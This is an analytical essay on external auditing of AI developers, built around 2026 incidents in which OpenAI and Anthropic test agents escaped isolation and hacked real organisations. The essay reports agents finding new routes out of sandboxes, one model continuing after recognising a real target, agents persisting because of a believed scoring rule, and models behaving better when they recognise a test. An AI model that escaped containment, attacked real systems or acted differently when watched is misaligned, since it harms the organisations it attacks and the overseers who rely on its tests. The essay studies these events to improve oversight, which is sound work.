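The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of 2026 and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 with rapid investment. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and access to code and intermediate models, but an AAL-2 audit would also include records of the company's decisions and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. AAL-3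 requires assessors to have the authority to pursue any concern they choose, which none of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have.

The paper was written partly by people at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would probably get more work if auditing became common. This gives them an interest in promoting auditing, though that interest hardly affects the paper's description of what each level could miss.

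**How long a result stays valid.** The paper proposes that an audit conclusion lapse when something it depends on changes materially, such as the model version or the filter settings, rather than after a fixed number of months. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model's behavior for changes. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and the paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on this. A strict rule could invalidate an audit every week, while a loose one could let a company change its system gradually until the audit no longer described it.

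As of January 2026, philanthropies and the AI companies themselves paid for most assessments. The authors want auditors' fees not to depend on their findings, but they recognise that this isn't enough to make auditors independent. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. They would require someone other than the audited company to provide the money only from AAL-3 upwards, so companies could still pay for their own audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels that are feasible soonest.

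The paper lists several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. It does not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund, provided that someone also checks the auditors' work. The paper notes that insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results. But an insurer's losses are capped at its policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that would cost far more than that limit.

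**Internal audit.** Some companies have an internal audit team that is partly independent of the people who build their products. The team can work all year and may see records that outsiders would not get, so it could be well placed to notice when staff ignore a control. But its members are still employees, and outsiders rarely see their reports. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure the public by itself. An outside auditor could still test a sample of the team's work instead of starting from nothing.

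### Legal duties and the White House accord

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign it must have independent external evaluations of their models, including after release, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. A company that signs and complies is presumed to conform to the EU's AI Act, the law that the code supplements. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

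The exception for companies that cannot find an assessor could matter a lot. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time for specialised nonprofits and government institutes on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. The legal benefit also gives companies a stronger reason to want a favourable result, and therefore a lenient assessor.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts the relevant provisions of that law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as background for their grades. An annual audit would be frequent enough for a company's governance, but by the paper's reasoning far too infrequent for filters and models that change every few weeks.

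President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as including "independent assessments of our safety controls". OpenAI picked the four assessors and agreed different terms with each. Most of their initial work concerns how its models behave, so the programme will provide little direct evidence about whether OpenAI's safety controls work until METR's second assessment and Transluce's 2027 study are complete.

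Brundage and colleagues also suggest that businesses which adopt an audited AI system could use the passed audit in court as evidence that they took reasonable care, and that developers might use one in a similar way. A court would then need to know the audit's scope and level, since an AAL-1 audit of one model is poor evidence that the developer took care with its other models. To keep standards up, Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

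## How much could a favourable rating of an AI developer show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Outsiders had graded or reviewed both companies in the preceding months, so the incidents are the closest so far to a test of those assessments.

### The break-ins of 2026

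To learn what safeguards a new model needs, developers test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. They give the model a practice target and tell it to break in. Isolation is the control that should stop the model from reaching the internet and attacking a real target.

OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An OpenAI team saw such cases in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what it meant. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests. By 8 July agents had found another way out, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging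 Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

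These were different kinds of failure. OpenAI had a barrier, and its models found ways round it, so the design was not good enough for models this capable. Anthropic had no working barrier, although it and its contractor both believed there was one. Anyone who had read Anthropic's instructions to its models would have been told that the tests were offline.

### What outside assessors had examined

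Nobody had given either company a high grade. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, the current edition when Anthropic's first break-ins happened, the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D for existential safety. It also complained that leaders at firms including Anthropic and OpenAI talked about the risks but had not yet introduced credible monitoring and control inside their companies. The warning was fair, but the institute criticised the whole industry in much the same terms, so readers could not tell from it which company had a hole in its test environment.

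Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the next set of grades on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. This time the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader range of tests for dangerous abilities. None of the index's 37 indicators measures whether a company runs such tests in a sealed environment. One covers containment, but it is in the section that grades companies' published safety frameworks. A company could therefore earn credit for testing its models' hacking skills without anyone checking that the tests were safe to run.

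OpenAI had also told the institute that it used software to monitor its staff's AI coding agents, and that this software covered everything the agents did in all standard uses inside the company. Even if that was true, the software may not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were mostly copies of a research model taking tests under reduced safeguards. The institute did notice a related gap. OpenAI had said that outsiders finished testing its models only after a period of broad use inside the company, which the institute called "largely unassessed".

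METR had more access than the institute. It read Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 without redactions and published its review in March 2026 (METR, 2026). The break-ins involved three other models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic also says it saw no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, so even a review that correctly judged the risk of sabotage could have missed this problem.

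METR's *Featured Research* lists two more assessments that came closer. In March, METR published the results of an exercise in which it attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and in May it published a report on frontier risks in February and March. Both looked at agents inside the companies. However, the first known break-ins came in April. Anthropic's tests also ran on separate infrastructure, without the monitoring it applies to models the public uses.

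| Date | Incidents | Outside assessments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | AI Safety Index, winter edition |
| March 2026 | | METR reviews the report on Opus 4.6 and attacks Anthropic's monitoring of agents |
| April | Earliest Anthropic break-ins | |
| 19 May | | METR's report on February and March |
| 26 May | An OpenAI agent first reaches the internet without permission | |
| 3 June | | AI Safety Index stops collecting evidence for its summer edition |
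| 7 July | | Press reports the summer grades |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents | |

No outside assessor appears to have reported, before these dates, that either company's test environments were sealed. The incidents therefore show a gap in what the assessments covered, not that a rating was wrong. If an auditor had passed OpenAI's isolation in June, the break-in would be strong evidence against that auditor's methods. Since none appears to have done so, the break-in is little evidence of how well METR or the institute did its work.

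Whether an assessor with the right scope would have found the problem at Anthropic depends on the method. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, so an assessor who read 300 at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing one, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. But the assessor could have discovered the open connection in a few minutes by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

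Such a check would not have been enough at OpenAI, because its models used weaknesses that nobody there had known about. An assessor who went through the company's records and talked to staff in June might still have learned that agents had already got out once.

Outsiders investigated OpenAI afterwards, within limits that OpenAI set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. They published 91 pages, but those dates excluded the warnings in May and June and most of the time before OpenAI noticed the break-in. OpenAI (2026) described their task as an assessment of how the models behaved. It also worked with a security company, CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what had happened. The public has to rely mainly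 on OpenAI to explain why staff didn't act on the early warnings.

### How far the comparison with banks and factories holds

The record of bank ratings and factory audits is a useful guide only if AI developers resemble banks and factories in the ways that matter, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

Researchers could test bank ratings against about 550 failures, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, too few for any study of disasters to settle whether its ratings work. Suppose that three of the nine eventually have a disaster, and that none of them is among the three best rated. Meaningless grades would produce this apparent success by chance about 24% of the time.

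Researchers could instead count smaller failures, which are more common. They might record how often a model gets out of a test environment, how often staff skip an approval, and how long a known weakness goes unfixed. These are also closer to what a rating of controls should measure. But a developer with few small failures could still be unprepared for a large one, as could a factory with few ordinary injuries.

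AI systems also change much faster than banks do. METR's review in March had covered none of the three models involved in Anthropic's break-ins. A control can become inadequate without changing, because the next model may be better at finding its weaknesses. After OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused, the agents found a new route almost immediately. An audit of the repaired isolation could have been out of date within a day.

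An assessor can reduce this problem by testing isolation against the company's most capable model and naming the models its conclusion covers. Some of what matters also changes slowly. The three Claude models were different, but the same misunderstanding about internet access let them all out of isolation, and it went unnoticed from April to July. Someone should have been responsible for checking the connection before each test, and someone should have been reading the logs. Assessors can examine whether a company has such arrangements and whether staff follow them, and their findings may stay true for longer than any result about a particular model.

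Models may also recognise a test and behave better because of it, much as the managers in Karachi reportedly prepared for audits. But models can be wrong about whether they are in a test. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be a real attack, and then persuaded itself that everything around it was a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

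OpenAI's agents made a different mistake. Many already had the answer they needed but kept working on the break-in for days because they believed the test's scoring rule required more. OpenAI's version of the test did not use that rule.

A model's good behaviour in a test is therefore uncertain evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This is a smaller problem for someone assessing controls, because the model's beliefs don't affect whether a test environment has an open internet connection or whether an engineer read last week's logs. An assessor can also study records of ordinary use, when the model had less reason to think it was being tested.

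Finally, assessors may not be independent. Unlike bank examiners, assessors of AI developers mostly need the developer's permission to see its records. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which in effect let it use their models for free. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers pay some outside testers, and names OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An assessor that relies on a developer for access or money may hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship.

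This makes AI developers less like banks and more like the factories that hire their own auditors. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that such auditors become more honest when someone else chooses them, pays them and checks their work. But Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for refusing an audit, whereas a developer that dislikes an assessor can often stop cooperating unless a law requires the audit.

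Audits of AI developers seem to have the same problems of scope as other audits. RINA's subcontractor inspected Ali Enterprises, and a SOC 2 report can leave out the firm that hosts a company's servers. Anthropic's break-ins began in a contractor's test environment, which an audit of Anthropic's own systems could easily have left out. If a contractor serves several developers, one fault in its environment could affect all of them, so good ratings for each developer would not be independent evidence.

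AI developers should be much easier to assess than banks in one respect, because a developer can run the same test many times, with and without a control, and save a record of every step. Nobody can rerun March 2023 to find out whether SVB would have survived with a stricter limit on interest-rate risk. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the day after it began its review. OpenAI rechecked its training records with improved monitoring software and found that unauthorised communication between agents had been increasing during one training run.

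Those records had existed for weeks or months before anyone read them in this way, so a company with detailed logs still needs someone whose job is to examine them. An outside assessor would also need to know that the company had kept all the logs and handed over the right ones.

The reasons why ratings of banks and factories mislead therefore probably apply to AI developers too, but the figures from those industries do not. Bank data can be used to estimate roughly how much a composite 2 should lower the odds of failure, but there is no comparable figure for a C+ on the AI Safety Index.

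### What a pass is worth

Without such a figure, a reader can at least work out what it would depend on. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer has a serious gap in its controls, and that an assessor passes 90% of the developers that don't have one. The other 10% fail because of a false alarm. Out of 100 developers like this, 40 have a gap and 60 are sound, and 54 of the sound ones pass. The rest depends on the detection rate, or how many of the 40 gaps the assessor finds:

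| Detection rate | Developers with a gap that pass | All developers that pass | Chance of a gap after a pass | Chance of a gap after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 58 | 7% | 86% |
| 50% | 20 | 74 | 27% | 77% |
| 10% | 36 | 90 | 40% | 40% |

The assessor in the bottom row fails one in ten developers that have a gap and one in ten that don't, so neither a pass nor a fail is evidence of whether a developer has a gap.

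The 40% starting point is invented. A pass from the assessor in the middle row would lower a 10% estimate of the chance of a gap to about 6%, and an 80% estimate to 69%.

A narrow scope has the same effect as a poor detection rate. An assessor might find nine gaps in ten wherever they look, but examine only the areas that contain half of all serious gaps. Developers whose gap lies elsewhere will pass as often as sound ones, 90% of the time. Half of all developers with a gap will therefore pass, so a pass leaves a 27% chance of a gap, the same as for an assessor who looks everywhere and finds half. For someone worried about the isolation of test environments in early 2026, every assessment that left isolation out was in the bottom row of the table.

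A pass also becomes weaker evidence over time. Suppose the best of these assessors has just passed a developer, leaving a 7% chance of a gap, and each month after that there is a 5% chance that a new gap opens and stays open. After six months the chance of a gap is about 32%, which is higher than it would be on the day of a pass from the assessor who finds half of gaps.

A second opinion can help if it is independent. If two assessors who each find half of all gaps both pass a developer, the chance that the developer has a gap drops from 40% to about 17%. If they worked from the same documents and would miss the same gaps, the chance stays at 27%, as it was after the first pass.

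### How to measure the detection rate

No assessor of AI developers appears to have published its detection rate. Anyone estimating one could use methods from industries that audit more.

The most direct way to estimate an assessor's detection rate is to plant faults. Before the assessor arrives, somebody introduces harmless but realistic weaknesses, such as an approval missing from the records or a test environment that can connect to a monitored dummy address outside. The assessor knows that there may be planted faults but not how many or where. If the assessor finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 60%, and a pass in the example above would leave a 23% chance of a gap.

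However, this detection rate is based on only twenty faults, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The chance that a fault remains after a pass could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Assessors could narrow the range by pooling results from several audits.

The choice of faults matters even more, because a developer that planted its own could choose easy ones and make a friendly assessor look excellent. Someone else should design them. Even an honest designer can plant only the kinds of fault that people have thought of. OpenAI's models got out through weaknesses that nobody would have known to plant, and an assessor's success with familiar faults is weak evidence that they would have found those.

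Back-checks like those in Gujarat can be used to estimate a detection rate without planting faults. Suppose a second team assesses the same company without seeing the first team's results. The first team finds 12 serious gaps and the second finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The first team therefore found 4 of the 8 gaps the second team found, which suggests a detection rate of 50% and a total of about 24 gaps (12 ÷ 0.5). Together, the two teams found 16 of them.

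This estimate is too favourable if both teams rely on the same documents, because their lists of gaps may then overlap heavily even though each team has missed half the gaps. The second team should therefore use different methods and have at least as much access as the first.

The third option is to compare ratings with later incidents, as researchers have done with banks. For AI developers, this comparison could mislead. In 2026, the two companies whose models are known to have broken into other organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic, also had the two highest grades in the July index. Taken at face value, this might suggest that good grades predict incidents.

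A better explanation is that companies find incidents when they look for them. Anthropic found its six bad runs because it read through 141,006, and the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. A company that had never looked would have no incidents on record. For a fair comparison, every company would have to search its logs in the same way and report how many runs it searched as well as what it found, so that researchers could compare rates. Anthropic's rate was about 1 in 23,500.

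They would also have to agree on what kind of failure each incident was. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) describes the incidents as hacking. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure in its models' behaviour, because the models had false information about where they were. If Anthropic is right, the incidents should count against a rating of its controls but hardly at all against a rating of its models. The company has an interest in this classification. The open connection supports it, but Opus 4.7's decision to continue after recognising a real target fits it less well.

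Researchers could start with public records of incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments and dates them to between April and July, which is enough to match them with the ratings current at the time. However, the summary is AI-generated, and the entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, so a researcher would want to check it against the company's own account.

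Real incidents can also test whether examiners notice faults, just as deliberately planted faults do. Once a company discovers that a gap was open from April to July, it can list everyone who examined that part of the company in those months and ask who should have noticed. In this case, the list would begin with Anthropic and Irregular, which both missed the gap. A few dozen such cases from several companies would give a rough detection rate for gaps that occur in practice.

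Studies of how many gaps an assessor misses need funding, but a developer and its assessor would gain little from learning that the assessor misses half of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund studies of audit quality and publish the results.

### Should such ratings be public?

Outsiders can compare ratings with incidents only if they can see the ratings, and in banking they mostly can't.

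Morgan Lewis reports that comment letters on the proposed revision of CAMELS included a suggestion to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. In American Banker's *Make Camels Ratings Public Already*, Karen Petrou, a consultant on financial regulation, also argues for making the ratings public. She thinks banks usually get into trouble because supervisors are too slow to stop bad practices they have already seen. If supervisors had to publish their ratings, she argues, analysts could spot the ones that made no sense, and embarrassment would push supervisors to act. She would publish only the composite rating and keep the examination report secret.

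Regulators and community bankers opposed the idea when she raised it in 2001. The regulators worried that they would no longer be able to speak frankly to a troubled bank, and that disclosing what they had said could cause it to fail.

Publishing supervisory grades, as Petrou proposes, would be better for holding supervisors accountable than for warning customers. Banks that later failed had a good grade about half the time over their last five years, so for much of that period publication would have reassured depositors who should have been worried. Petrou also suspects that the grades lag behind events. But if SVB's grade of 2 had been published in 2021, outsiders could have asked how it fitted with the bank's publicly known rapid growth.

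A bad grade can cause a run that destroys a bank. An AI developer has no depositors, so a bad grade may drive away customers or investors but is much less likely to bring about the disaster that the raters warned of. The best reason for keeping bank ratings secret therefore doesn't apply to AI developers.

The worry about candour is more serious for AI developers, though, because unlike banks they can often refuse to be assessed. The institute behind the AI Safety Index publishes every grade, but companies show it little that isn't already public. METR and Apollo Research have seen far more, under terms they negotiated with the developers. If every private assessment led to a public grade, some companies would presumably allow fewer assessments or tell staff to be careful about what they wrote down.

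One piece of evidence on the other side comes from the summer of 2026, when one company's disclosure led another to be more open. Anthropic says it began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. It would be unwise to rely on this happening every time, because OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, without knowing who was behind it, five days before OpenAI came forward. Both companies were also disclosing incidents, which is different from letting an outsider publish a judgement on the company.

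Publishing a rating can also reassure people who should stay worried. One of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised companies for "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences matter little for the largest risks. Companies could use the institute's own grades in the same way. A developer with a C+ can truthfully advertise the best safety grade in the industry, and few of its customers will look up what the grade covers. In the example above, if the assessor finds half of all gaps, a developer that passes still has a 27% chance of having a serious gap, so a customer who takes a pass to mean "safe" is making a large mistake.

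Publishing an assessor's full report would correct that mistake but create another risk, because a list of weak controls is useful to an attacker. Anthropic held back most of the records of its break-ins to protect the organisations involved. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public gets a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions.

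Under this compromise, the redactions could remove what a reader most needs, as happened when TÜV SÜD's declaration on the Brumadinho dam left out the safety factor. Much of that information is harmless to publish. An attacker learns little from the dates of an assessment, the areas it left out, the number of tests, how many of them failed, or the assessor's record with planted faults, but these details would help a reader decide how far to trust a pass. A grade published alone attracts attention and gives the reader no basis for discounting it.

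Details of a weakness could be withheld until the company has fixed it. A 180-day delay, like the one suggested for banks, would make a rating of an AI developer nearly useless to a customer, because the company would probably have replaced the models by then. But the delay wouldn't hinder a researcher who wants to know whether the assessor's ratings had been any good.
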